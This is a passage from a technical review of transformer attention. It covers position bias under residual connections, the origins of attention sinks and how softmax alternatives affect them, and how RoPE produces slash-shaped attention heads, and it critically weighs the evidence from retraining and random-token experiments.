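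Deep language models do not in fact collapse onto their first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual connection and let its strength vary. In their model, layer $t$ has the matrix

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ describes how attention moves information between tokens and $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from attention. Under boundedness conditions like those of Wu and colleagues, the outcome at infinite depth depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. If it is infinite, everything collapses onto the first token. Any constant positive share leads to collapse, which is where the four-token example was heading after five layers.

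Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, at finite depth, extra layers shift influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones. These results assume that later tokens also direct their attention later in the text, and they do not guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence across positions. In a three-token example that meets the researchers' assumptions, the middle token has 84% of the influence.

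### The dispute over trained coefficients

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten pretrained models, five with ALiBi and five that use RoPE, on three collections of text. This made 30 settings, all with 256-token inputs. They estimated $\lambda_t$ from the lengths of the vectors in each layer,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert + \lVert \mathrm{Attn}^{(t)}\rVert - \lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert},$$

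where $X^{(t-1)}$ and $X^{(t)}$ are the token vectors before and after the attention output $\mathrm{Attn}^{(t)}$ is added. If the incoming vectors have length 10 and the attention output has length 2 at a right angle to them, $\lambda_t$ is 0.11.

For the ALiBi models, they set all content logits to zero, which leaves only the mask and the distance penalty. This doesn't work for RoPE because it rotates the queries and keys themselves, so for the RoPE models they averaged the actual contributions of attention, including the values, over many texts.

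They scored each prediction by how far influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to match the profile measured with gradients of the predicted token's probability. The average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with every $\lambda_t$ set to one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values. The estimated values gave the best match in all 30 settings. The result was similar when they measured influence on one of the text collections by blanking out one token at a time. The theory also predicted the direction of change when they made the attention outputs of six models 20% weaker or stronger, although four of the 24 measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

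Chowdhury, writing about an earlier version of this paper, calls its claim of an architectural prior "partially circular" because the coefficients come from pretrained networks. The revised version stresses that the coefficients are estimated only from forward passes, never from the influence profiles they are meant to predict. It also describes Chowdhury's formula as the special case of its own theory in which attention is even and mixing is constant. In that case the late rise is one token wide, and at any constant $\alpha$ it disappears as layers are added.

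None of the estimates depend on the result being predicted, so the prediction is not circular. But Chowdhury's underlying complaint still holds. The $\lambda_t$ depend on what the model learned, and for the RoPE models so do the attention weights and values. The good match therefore shows that these quantities together account for most of a trained model's profile, but it doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. The ALiBi results come closest to separating the two, because only the mixing comes from training. Two of the ALiBi models, Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B, had distances of 0.05 or less on all three collections.

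Using random weights avoids this problem, but the results then describe a model that nobody uses. The late rise that Chowdhury describes also differs in shape from the broad rise in trained models, so the theory of the untrained network cannot by itself explain the trained profile.

### Word order in untrained NoPE networks

Uniform attention also gives a network information about token order without any positional encoding. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) traces this information to the overlap between neighbouring averages. The output at position 9 is the average of nine value vectors, and the output at position 10 is the average of the same nine and one more, so the two outputs are similar. If the value vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $i<j$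 is $\sqrt{i/j}$. This is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10, and 0.75 for positions 9 and 16.

To measure this, Zuo and colleagues took pairs of tokens at different distances before a given token and calculated how often the nearer one's vector was more similar to the given token's. Chance is about 0.5. In untrained six-layer NoPE networks, the score was 0.47 to 0.49 for the initial token vectors, at least 0.97 after one layer, and at least 0.99 from the second layer on. Training on tasks such as addition and reversing a string of digits lowered the last-layer score to between 0.76 and 0.85.

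The effect depends on the starting parameters as well as the mask. Zuo and colleagues found it when they drew the parameters with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.02, but not with 0.2. The earlier estimate of the logits suggests that at 0.2 each head picks out one arbitrary token, and so no longer produces overlapping averages. Causal attention therefore tends to produce the effect at ordinary starting scales, but other parameters can remove it.

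Li and colleagues examined another consequence of averaging. If the value vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance of the average at position $i$ is $1/i$ times that of a single value. The standard deviation therefore falls to half its position-1 value at position 4 and to 18% at position 32. In an untrained attention block with 32 tokens, the measured standard deviations followed this curve almost exactly. The first token stands out because its output is a single value vector rather than an average of several.

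Chi and colleagues had proposed that NoPE models get positional information from this shrinking variance. Zuo and colleagues found that vector lengths tend to fall with position in untrained networks, but training often disturbs the order, and in one example the last layer reversed it. The similarities between neighbours survived training better. Neither measurement shows that a trained model uses the signal.

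### Influence without a sink

Because an untrained network already gives the first token a special role, these results may seem to show where attention sinks come from. Chowdhury reads them this way, arguing that the growth of influence towards the start of the text proves that geometry forces sinks before training makes use of them. Wu and colleagues also connect sinks to the collapse theorem.

An attention sink is a property of the attention weights, and the four-token example has no sink. In both layers, the last token gives the first a weight of 0.25, the same as it gives every other token. The first token's influence is higher, at 0.521, because the vectors of tokens 2, 3 and 4 each contain some of token 1 after the first layer. In an untrained model with a 2,048-token text, the last token gives the first about 0.05% of its attention.

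The threshold that Gu and colleagues use for sinks makes the same point. Averaged over the positions of a 64-token text, even attention gives the first token a weight of

$$\frac{1}{64}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{64}\Big) = 0.074,$$

far below their cutoff of 0.3. This agrees with their finding that sinks appear only after a thousand or more training steps. The inference fails in the other direction as well, since trained sinks often contribute little to the output.

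The variance result is a more plausible precursor of attention sinks because it identifies something unusual about the first token's vector that training could exploit, and it does not depend on equating influence with attention. However, it describes the outputs of attention, and the weights that produce those outputs are nearly uniform.

### Why persistence does not prove cause

Chowdhury concludes from the pretrained Qwen2 profile that the U shape persists as an architectural baseline that ordinary training does not overcome. But training could also have produced a U shape. Recent words help predict the next one, and Wu and colleagues suggest that writers often put important information at the beginning and end of a text. A model that learned to use both patterns would have a U-shaped profile regardless of its profile before training.

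The differences between the two profiles allow for this possibility. The late rise widened from one token to a tenth of the text or more, and the valley became about ten times deeper. In a separate run, Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps and saw the valley deepen relative to the last token's influence. If training had merely failed to remove the initial shape, the valley should have stayed about as deep.

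Chowdhury attributes the deepening to the gradients. Tokens in the middle have little influence on the output, so they receive weak training signals, and the model is slow to learn to use them. This is plausible for a particular text, but all positions share the same query, key and value matrices, so what a head learns from examples near the ends can also apply in the middle. One hundred steps on 50 documents is also too little training to show how the pattern would develop with further training.

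A pattern's absence at random weights is also weak evidence that the architecture plays no part in it. Attention sinks and previous-token heads are both absent before training, but training produces them so regularly that the architecture must make them easy to learn.

Determining the cause requires retraining with a different starting condition or different data. Li and colleagues changed the starting condition to study attention sinks, evening out the variance across positions before pretraining. Wu and colleagues varied the data in small attention-only networks and found U-shaped retrieval accuracy only when the training examples favoured both ends of the sequence.

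## Retraining the model with one component changed

The most direct way to test whether a component causes an attention pattern is to train two models that differ only in that component and compare their attention. Researchers have done this to study positional encodings and, far more extensively, attention sinks.

### Comparing heads across models

The proof that a NoPE model can recover token positions doesn't show whether a trained one will behave like a model with an absolute or a relative encoding. To test this, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters, each with one of five designs: a sinusoidal encoding, T5's relative bias, ALiBi, RoPE or NoPE. They used the same hyperparameters for all of them, and trained from scratch because they found no public language models that used these encodings and shared the same training data.

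Comparing attention between two such models is awkward because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the third head of one model has no natural counterpart in the other. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave both models the same input, compared every head in a layer of model $A$ with every head in the same layer of model $B$, and kept the smallest distance:

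$$D^{(l)}(A,B) = \min_{P \in A_l,\; Q \in B_l} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{JSD}(P_t \,\Vert\, Q_t).$$

Here $P_t$ is row $t$ of a head's attention pattern, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of weights are from their average. It is 0 for identical rows and about 0.69 for rows that put weight on entirely different tokens. If one head splits its weight evenly between two tokens and the other puts all of it on the first, the divergence is 0.22.

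The inputs came from SCAN, a dataset in which the model translates commands such as "jump twice and run left" into sequences of actions. The attention patterns of the model without positional encoding (NoPE) were most similar to those of the model with T5's relative bias and least similar to those of the models with sinusoidal and rotary encodings. This held across layers and text lengths.

These distances mean little without a baseline, which is the distance between two NoPE models trained with different seeds. If a NoPE model and a RoPE model are 0.10 apart, and the two NoPE models are also 0.10 apart, there is no sign that the encoding made a difference. If the two NoPE models are only 0.02 apart, the encoding is a much better explanation for the 0.10 distance. One extra seed gives only one sample of this variation, so detecting small differences between encodings would require several.

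Taking the minimum also makes the comparison lenient. With 12 heads per layer, it uses only the most similar of 144 pairs, so two layers would have a distance close to zero if they shared one nearly identical head and the other eleven were very different. The result shows that the NoPE model has some heads much like those of the T5-style model, but the rest of each layer could differ. A stricter test would pair each head in one layer with a different head in the other and average the distances.

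On most tasks, all the models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, so their attention at those lengths is unlikely to differ just because some models failed to learn the task, which is a common problem with retraining.

### What changes the sink rate

Gu and colleagues used the same approach on attention sinks, changing the architecture, the data and the optimisation in turn. Their standard model was a Llama-style transformer with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and 80 heads. After training on 5 billion tokens, 18.18% of its heads had a sink on the first token, and its validation loss was 3.73. (The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

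Sinks appeared with every positional encoding tested. The rate was 18% with RoPE, 20% with no positional encoding (NoPE), 21% with ALiBi, 33% with either kind of absolute encoding and 36% with a relative bias, although the model with the relative bias trained badly and had a loss of 5.45. The differences among these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary between seeds. But the NoPE result shows that a model doesn't need a positional encoding to single out the first token.

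Changing the softmax had a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues replaced its exponential with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1, and left out the division by the total. The sink rate fell to 0.44%, and the loss improved slightly to 3.70. Restoring the division while keeping the sigmoid raised the rate to 30.24%. Sinks therefore depend on the division and don't require the exponential. In models with a billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid cut the rate from 45.11% to 2.46%, and the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10.

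Without normalisation, a head could fall below the 0.3 threshold for sinks simply because its weights are small. Gu and colleagues avoided this by dividing the weights by their total only when measuring sinks.

Changing the training data could also remove or move sinks, even with the architecture unchanged. Sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues cut the training text far enough while keeping the number of steps fixed. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14.08% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 1.98% on the first. When they put the same fixed token second or third in every sequence, the sink moved to that token. The causal mask was the same in all these runs, so it may favour the first token but does not force the sink to be there.

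Optimisation settings also changed the sink rate. Without weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, 15% of heads had sinks. Raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate from 18% to 41%, while the loss rose only from 3.73 to 3.80. At a weight decay of 5, the sinks were gone, but the loss was 5.24 and the model had barely learned. Lower learning rates also produced fewer sinks, even with extra training steps. The sink rate therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as on its architecture.

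### Attention that can add up to less than one

Several designs let a head put little or no weight on any token. One adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{a_{im}}}.$$

With $b=0$, this is softmax-plus-one. If each head learns its own $b$, it is the learned sink that OpenAI uses in its gpt-oss models. Both are equivalent to adding an extra key that belongs to no token and has a value vector of zero. If a head can attend to two tokens, each with a logit of −3, ordinary softmax gives them 0.5 each. Softmax-plus-one gives them about 0.045 each, and the other 0.91 goes to the extra key, which adds nothing to the output.

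Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and instead multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, propose a different function:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(e^{a_{ij}}-1)}{\sum_{m \le i} |e^{a_{im}}-1|}.$$

Logits of 2, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.91, 0 and 0. If every logit is negative, all the weights are zero. Zuhri and colleagues also tried a "rectified-only" version that leaves negative logits out of the denominator, so its weights sum to one whenever at least one logit is positive.

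They compared these designs in short training runs of 10,000 steps, using models with 340 million parameters:

| Type of attention | Heads giving the first token more than 0.2 | Heads giving it more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 47.97% | 34.89% |
| Rectified-only | 33.08% | 25.60% |
| Softmax-plus-one | 24.38% | 16.36% |
| Learned sink | 19.34% | 8.78% |
| Gated | 5.00% | 2.00% |
| Softpick | 0.02% | 0.00% |

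Zuhri and colleagues also measured sinks in softmax and softpick models that they trained for longer. The share of softmax heads that exceeded 0.3 was 63.41% at 340 million parameters and 52 billion tokens, and 14.96% at 1.8 billion parameters and 104 billion tokens. Softpick had no sinks at either size.

The rectified-only function also allows a head to output zero, but Zuhri and colleagues suspect that heads can get stuck there because negative logits receive no gradient. An "off" state can apparently replace a sink only if training can move heads in and out of it.

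The table somewhat overstates the differences, because Zuhri and colleagues applied the thresholds to the raw weights. If the extra key takes half of a head's attention and the first token takes half of the rest, the first token has a weight of 0.25. It then doesn't count as a sink at the 0.3 threshold, even though it gets as much attention as all the other real tokens combined. The gated model doesn't have this problem, as its softmax weights still sum to one.

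Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measures the first token's share of the attention that goes to real tokens, which excludes attention to the extra key that serves as a learned sink. In models with 124 million parameters, adding this sink reduced the first token's share from 6.0% to 0.5%, averaged over all heads, while the extra key took 31% of all attention. The first token's value vector was less than half as long as the others in the softmax model, but had ordinary length in the model with the learned sink. So the learned sink replaces the sink on the first token.

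### Why do sinks form?

Researchers have three main explanations for attention sinks. According to the normalisation explanation, softmax forces heads to put surplus weight somewhere. The variance explanation is that the first token stands out from the start because its attention output is not an average, and heads learn to attend to it during training. The do-nothing explanation is that heads often have nothing useful to add, so they learn to attend to a token with a tiny value vector. All three can be partly true, and the disagreement is mostly about which of them is enough to produce a sink.

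Gu and colleagues' sigmoid experiment fits all three explanations. An unnormalised sigmoid leaves no surplus weight to be placed, lets a head output almost nothing, and produces sums rather than averages, so the first token's output no longer has the highest variance. Restoring normalisation reverses all three changes. Softmax-plus-one is similarly ambiguous. When all logits are zero, as they nearly are before training, the variance of the first token's attention output is 4 times that of the fourth token's under softmax, but only about 1.6 times under softmax-plus-one.

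#### Evidence for the variance explanation

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li and colleagues tested the variance explanation by evening out the variance before training. They multiplied the attention output at position $i$ by either $\sqrt{i}$ (amplification) or $\sqrt{i/T}$ (attenuation), where $T$ is the maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. They then trained small Llama-style models for 200,000 steps and measured the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.25. With attenuation, the sink rate was close to zero at every length tested, from 32 to 512 tokens. Amplification reduced the rate considerably but did not eliminate sinks.

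Li and colleagues conclude that the early variance difference is causally related to sinks. However, the two corrections differ only by a constant factor of $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, which the output matrix could absorb. They even out the variance equally well, and models using either can represent the same functions. The difference in their sink rates must therefore come from something else, probably how the output's overall size affects training.

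Both corrections also assume that attention is spread nearly evenly across tokens. Once a head learns to attend to a single token, its output no longer shrinks with position, and the correction makes its output at position 1,024 about 32 times as large as at position 1. The experiment shows that rescaling attention outputs by position can prevent sinks, but it doesn't establish that the variance before training causes them.

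Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, provide more direct evidence from a trained Llama-2-7B. When they blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to any earlier tokens, its attention output was no longer an average and the token became a new sink. Increasing its output's distance from the mean had the same effect, but scaling up the whole output did not. This is good evidence that the trained model identifies its sink by the lack of averaging in its attention output. The experiments don't show why training produced heads that respond to this signal.

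Li, Jiang and colleagues also retrained models with 152 million parameters after adding a step that rescales each head's output to a standard size. This suppressed the sinks, and the average validation loss across four seeds fell from 2.781 to 2.742. They attribute the result to the more even variance. But the rescaling also prevents a head from producing a tiny output by attending to a token with a tiny value, so heads may have stopped using sinks because sinks no longer served that purpose. The lower loss suggests that, at this model size, the benefit of the rescaling outweighs whatever heads gain from being able to produce almost no output.

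Gu and colleagues' data experiments count against a strong version of the variance explanation. When the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, most sinks moved to the second token, even though the first was still the only one whose output was not an average. The variance difference may therefore explain why sinks usually form on the first token, but training can cause them to form on a different one.

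#### Evidence for the do-nothing explanation

Gated attention separates the explanations better than the sigmoid does. Each row of softmax attention weights still sums to one, and if the gates start out at about the same level for every token, the first token also keeps its variance advantage. Yet only 2% of heads had sinks in Zuhri and colleagues' comparison. Neither normalisation nor the early variance difference is enough to produce the usual number of sinks when a head can use its gate to output almost nothing.

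Gu and colleagues found further support in a second set of experiments, in which they gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73.34% of heads, and the first token in none. When they instead fixed the extra value at a vector of length 20, the extra key became a sink in only 1.51% of heads, while the first token became one in 25.88%. The loss hardly changed. The extra key evidently becomes a sink only when attending to it adds little to a head's output.

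The off switch also has to depend on the current token. Wang trained models with a gate on each value vector, computed from that vector alone, so a gate that silenced a value did so equally for every token that attended to it. These models still had attention sinks, because a head still needed somewhere harmless to attend when the current token required no update. With the more flexible of Wang's two gates, the first token received 7.1% of attention, slightly more than in the softmax model. Its value vector had an ordinary length, but the gate silenced it.

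In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest that it is useful for an attention head to do nothing because each round of attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors hard to tell apart. Sinks slow this mixing. When the researchers removed the opening marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word affected the other tokens' vectors much more than it did with the marker present. They predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and report support for both predictions from the Llama 3.1 family and their own training runs. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 80% of heads have strong sinks.

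The evidence on model size is mixed. In Wang's models, the extra key's share of attention grew from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million, as the prediction implies. But Zuhri and colleagues' larger softmax model had far fewer sinks than their smaller one. Among the model families Gu and colleagues examined, only Pythia tended to have more sinks at larger sizes. Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data.

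The do-nothing explanation also doesn't cover every sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* identifies sinks in vision transformers that broadcast useful information to many tokens. These look the same in the attention pattern as sinks that add nothing.

#### Could sinks be a by-product of training?

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, offer a version of the normalisation explanation in which heads don't need to do nothing. They study a simplified head that learns its logits and values directly. Let $s_i$ be token $i$'s weight and $u_i$ a measure of how much its value helps reduce the loss. Training changes the logit $a_i$ at a rate proportional to

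$$s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big).$$

In softmax attention, a token gains weight when its value is more helpful than the weighted average. Its value then receives a larger share of the training signal and becomes more helpful still, so a small early lead keeps growing. For a standard classification loss, Varre and colleagues prove that all the weight eventually goes to one token, even when spreading it out would work equally well. They did not see the same effect with a sigmoid without normalisation, which does not compare each value with the weighted average.

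They also trained two-layer transformers to continue a repeated pair of tokens. Models whose attention weights were positive and normalised had more sink heads than the alternatives. This is consistent with their theory, but heads also have nothing to do for long stretches of this task, so the do-nothing explanation predicts the same result. Gated attention is harder to explain with the theory, because it keeps the softmax and still trains values and logits together. The feedback could help explain why surplus attention ends up on one token instead of several, even if it isn't the reason for the surplus.

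#### More than one way to build a sink

Models can build sinks in different ways. Li, Jiang and colleagues trace the sink in Llama-2-7B from the first token's high variance to "massive activations", a few extremely large numbers in the token's vector. These later give the token a key that matches most queries. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that changing how the model normalises its token vectors can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink partly to a learned bias in its queries, which many other models don't have, and concludes that sinks have no universal mechanism. The need for a sink can also depend on the task. Ran-Milo's theorem applies only to tasks in which the model must output nothing until a trigger appears.

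### When the change also affects learning

Replacing a component changes how a model learns as well as what it can compute. Since sinks appear only after a thousand or more training steps, anything that slows learning can lower the sink rate for reasons unrelated to the component's function. A model with fewer sinks and a higher loss may be undertrained.

The 340-million-parameter softpick model has no sinks. Poor training is an unlikely reason, because its final training loss was within 0.004 of the softmax model's and its benchmark results were similar. The 1.8-billion-parameter softpick model also has no sinks, but the gap in training loss was 0.12, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 44%, compared with 49% for the softmax model. Zuhri and colleagues also found that 21% of the larger softpick model's heads produced almost no output for at least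 95% of tokens, compared with 9% in the smaller one.

Gu and colleagues' small sigmoid model had fewer sinks and a slightly lower loss than the softmax model, so slower learning can't explain the difference in sinks. Another variant, which used the raw logits as weights without normalisation, had no sinks, but its loss was higher, at 3.99, which makes it weaker evidence.

Models with similar losses may still have learned in different ways. Li and colleagues' amplified model did better than the standard model on one text collection, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 28.70 against 30.36, but worse on another, with 21.95 against 21.33. Perplexity averages over many kinds of prediction, so two models can have similar scores while being good at different things.

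Using the same hyperparameters for every model can still make the comparison unfair, because those settings may suit softmax better than its replacement. Zuhri and colleagues acknowledge this for their larger model. Tuning each design separately would be fairer, but then the models would differ in more than the changed component. It is therefore useful to compare models at equal loss as well as after equal training, and to put the component back, as Gu and colleagues did when they restored softmax's division step to sigmoid attention.

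Differences in loss can also be smaller than the variation between seeds. Wang trained each pair of models with the same seed and data order, which removes some of this variation. At 350 million parameters, adding a learned sink lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three pairs. The average reduction is about 0.010, but most of it comes from one seed.

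## Replacing the text with random tokens

Retraining a model with a different architecture also changes what it learns. Keeping one trained model and changing only its input avoids this problem. If an attention pattern survives when random tokens replace the text, it doesn't depend on grammar, subject matter or a sensible task. But both runs use the same weights, so the pattern may still depend on what the model learned in training.

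### Slash heads on real and random text

A *slash head* concentrates its attention at one fixed distance back, which appears as a diagonal line in a plot of the attention pattern. A previous-token head is a slash head with a distance of 1. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, define these heads by an average slash score. For an offset of $\Delta$ tokens and texts of length $N$, the score is

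$$s_\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N}\alpha_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. A head is slash-dominant at offset $\Delta$ if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

They set the threshold at 0.1 and tested Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which all use RoPE. The texts were 500 prompts from LongBenchV2, a long-document benchmark, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions so that attention sinks wouldn't distort the scores.

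Evenly spread attention would score about 0.0012, so the threshold is about 80 times higher. A head could reach it, for example, by putting a tenth of its weight on the token at the right distance at every position, or by putting all of its weight on that token at a tenth of positions.

All three models had slash heads at offsets from 0 to 4. In the Llama model, 50 of the 1,024 heads passed the threshold at offset 1, seven at offset 2, and one each at offsets 3 and 4.

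Cheng and colleagues then made 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens, giving every token in the vocabulary the same chance at each position. They divided each head's score on these prompts by its score on LongBenchV2. Most of the ratios were above one half, and many were above 1. The paper gives separate scores for up to three of the strongest heads per offset in each model, 38 scores in all. On random tokens, 19 of these rose, 14 fell and five stayed the same. A few examples show the range:

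| Head (layers and heads numbered from 0) | Offset | Real text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Llama, layer 1, head 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Llama, layer 12, head 12 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Qwen, layer 13, head 13 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| Qwen, layer 0, head 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.100 |
| Qwen, layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that most slash heads still qualify on random text if the threshold drops to 0.05. Lowering the threshold after changing the input makes the test easier to pass, but this matters little for the heads they list, because only five of the 38 scores fell below the original 0.1, all at offsets 3 or 4.

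The large increases, where a head's score more than doubles on random tokens, show that these heads' attention depends on the text. Something in ordinary prose draws their attention away from the previous token, and random tokens remove most of that effect. The diagonal line stays in the same position across inputs, but its strength varies with content.

### From near-constant vectors to a diagonal line

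The explanation that Cheng and colleagues give starts with the queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. In slash heads, these vectors are nearly the same for every token. To measure this, they stacked a head's queries into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The ratio

$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell^2}$$

is the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction. It equals 1 if all the queries lie on one line. They did the same for the keys. In each model, either the queries or the keys of the slash heads had an average $r_1$ above 0.9, while the average over all heads was lower.

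Head 26 in layer 14 of the Llama model, which has a slash at offset 1, is a typical case. Its $r_1$ is 0.965 for queries and 0.788 for keys, but only 0.271 for the token vectors that enter the layer. One direction accounts for 95% of the queries' squared length, while it takes 400 directions to account for the same share of the token vectors' squared length. The query and key weight matrices aren't close to rank one, so the similarity among queries and among keys must come from how these matrices act on the token vectors.

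Cheng and colleagues traced this in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings all have a similar component along a common axis, and the slash heads' matrices amplify it. Qwen instead adds a large learned bias to every query and key. These trained models evidently have the kind of shared component that Barbero and colleagues' hand-built previous-token head needed.

If both the queries and the keys are constant, the logit depends only on distance:

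$$a_{ij} \approx \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big).$$

Each term belongs to one pair of coordinates. RoPE fixes $\theta_\ell$, the angle by which the pair rotates per token. The amplitude $A_\ell$ depends on the lengths of the query and key in that pair, and the phase $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle between them before rotation. The amplitude and phase both come from learned parameters. If $\varphi_\ell = -\Delta\theta_\ell$ for every pair, all the cosines reach their maximum at distance $\Delta$.

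Suppose a head has three pairs that turn by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 radians per token, each with an amplitude of 4, and their phases align at distance 2. The token two places back has a logit of 12. The tokens one and three places back each have a logit of 9.5, so each gets about 9% as much weight as the token two places back.

The formula applies only when queries and keys are both nearly constant, but the rank measurements establish this for only one of them. When the keys vary, a key that matches the query well can outweigh the one at the favoured distance, which may be why real text weakens some of the slashes. Near-constant vectors also aren't always necessary for a slash. Head 3 in layer 26 of Gemma puts nearly all its weight on the current token, although its $r_1$ is only 0.775 for queries and 0.726 for keys. At offset 0, a head can also match each token to itself by content.

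#### Which rotations matter

To find out which rotations produce the slash, Cheng and colleagues sorted the coordinate pairs into fast, medium and slow groups. They then left about a tenth of all pairs unrotated, choosing them from one group at a time. For head 26 in layer 14 of Llama, the slash score fell from 0.516 to 0.077 when the unrotated pairs came from the fast group, but only to 0.509 for the medium group and 0.515 for the slow group.

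They conclude that fast and medium rotations both matter, but the evidence is much stronger for the fast ones. Some Gemma heads don't fit this conclusion. In one, the slash at offset 1 fell from 0.364 to 0.282 regardless of which group lost its rotations.

#### How common are near-constant vectors?

*TriAttention* (2026), which proposes a way to save memory during long reasoning, independently derives the same cosine formula. It measures how tightly vectors cluster by dividing the length of their mean by their average length, so identical vectors score 1. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of heads scored above 0.95, and the average score was between 0.977 and 0.980 on each of mathematics, code and chat.

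If near-constant vectors are this common, they can't distinguish slash heads from other heads. Even with a score of 0.98, the vectors can still vary with content. If they all have the same length and deviate from their mean direction by the same angle, the part that varies is about a fifth of each vector's length. *TriAttention* also computed the cosine curve from average queries and keys and compared it with the actual logits. The correlation was 0.72 for the first head of Qwen3-8B, which means that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in that head's logits. The average correlation across heads was above 0.5 in each of three models.

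#### Extra lines at long distances

In the three-pair example, the token 27 places back has a logit of 11.95, so it gets 95% as much weight as the intended target. This happens because all three pairs complete close to a whole number of turns between the two distances. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with constant queries and keys, the logit comes arbitrarily close to its highest value at infinitely many distances. Slow pairs can push these repeats further away but can't prevent them, so a single peak is possible only up to some text length.

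Du and colleagues show a previous-token head in Qwen3-8B with many such extra lines, which they call "ghost" sub-diagonals. They removed these lines by ignoring each coordinate pair at distances beyond its first full turn. Without retraining, this raised scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, for four of five models, including Qwen3-8B, which went from 35.7 to 40.0. However, the change also removes everything else that fast pairs contribute at long range, so the extra lines may not have been the cause of the lower scores.

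Cheng and colleagues also found faint slashes at offsets from 500 to 5,000 in Llama and Qwen, using a threshold of 0.001. On random tokens, one Qwen head's score at offset 937 rose from 0.0031 to 0.0067. The same head is slash-dominant at offsets 1 and 2, so the distant slash could be a repeat of the near one. In that case, RoPE's periodicity would have copied a slash that training produced.

### Is the pattern built into the architecture?

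The random-token test varies the input but never the weights, so it can't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that slash dominance is "intrinsic to the model architecture". By itself, the test shows a fixed learned pattern, or at least one whose position is fixed. *TriAttention* makes a safer claim, describing near-constant queries and keys as intrinsic to the *model*.

Their own results also suggest that the slashes depend on the weights. Every head in the Llama model has the same causal mask, softmax and RoPE speeds, yet only 50 have a slash at offset 1. A few have one at offset 2, and most have neither. These differences must come from the amplitudes and phases, which depend on learned parameters. Previous-token heads are also absent before training and can form without RoPE.

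The paper's theorem is more relevant to the architecture because it concerns training. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and its task is linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt alternates inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, and ends with a new input whose answer the model must predict. Within a prompt, every answer is the same linear function of its input, but the function changes from prompt to prompt.

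Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent begins by turning the first layer into a previous-token head. This head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention weight on the previous token, where $\epsilon$ shrinks as the prompt gets longer, and so attaches each input to its answer. The second layer then learns to find the answers whose inputs match the new input.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

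- Every token vector contains the same component $c$, separate from its content.
- For the coordinates that hold $c$, the cosines of the RoPE rotations add up to a sharp peak at distance 0 and are nearly flat at all other distances within the prompt. The remaining coordinates rotate very slowly.
- The first layer's queries and keys can read only $c$.
- The key, value and output matrices are fixed. Training changes only part of each query matrix, one layer at a time.
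- Prompts are very long compared with the number of possible inputs, which are all at right angles to one another.

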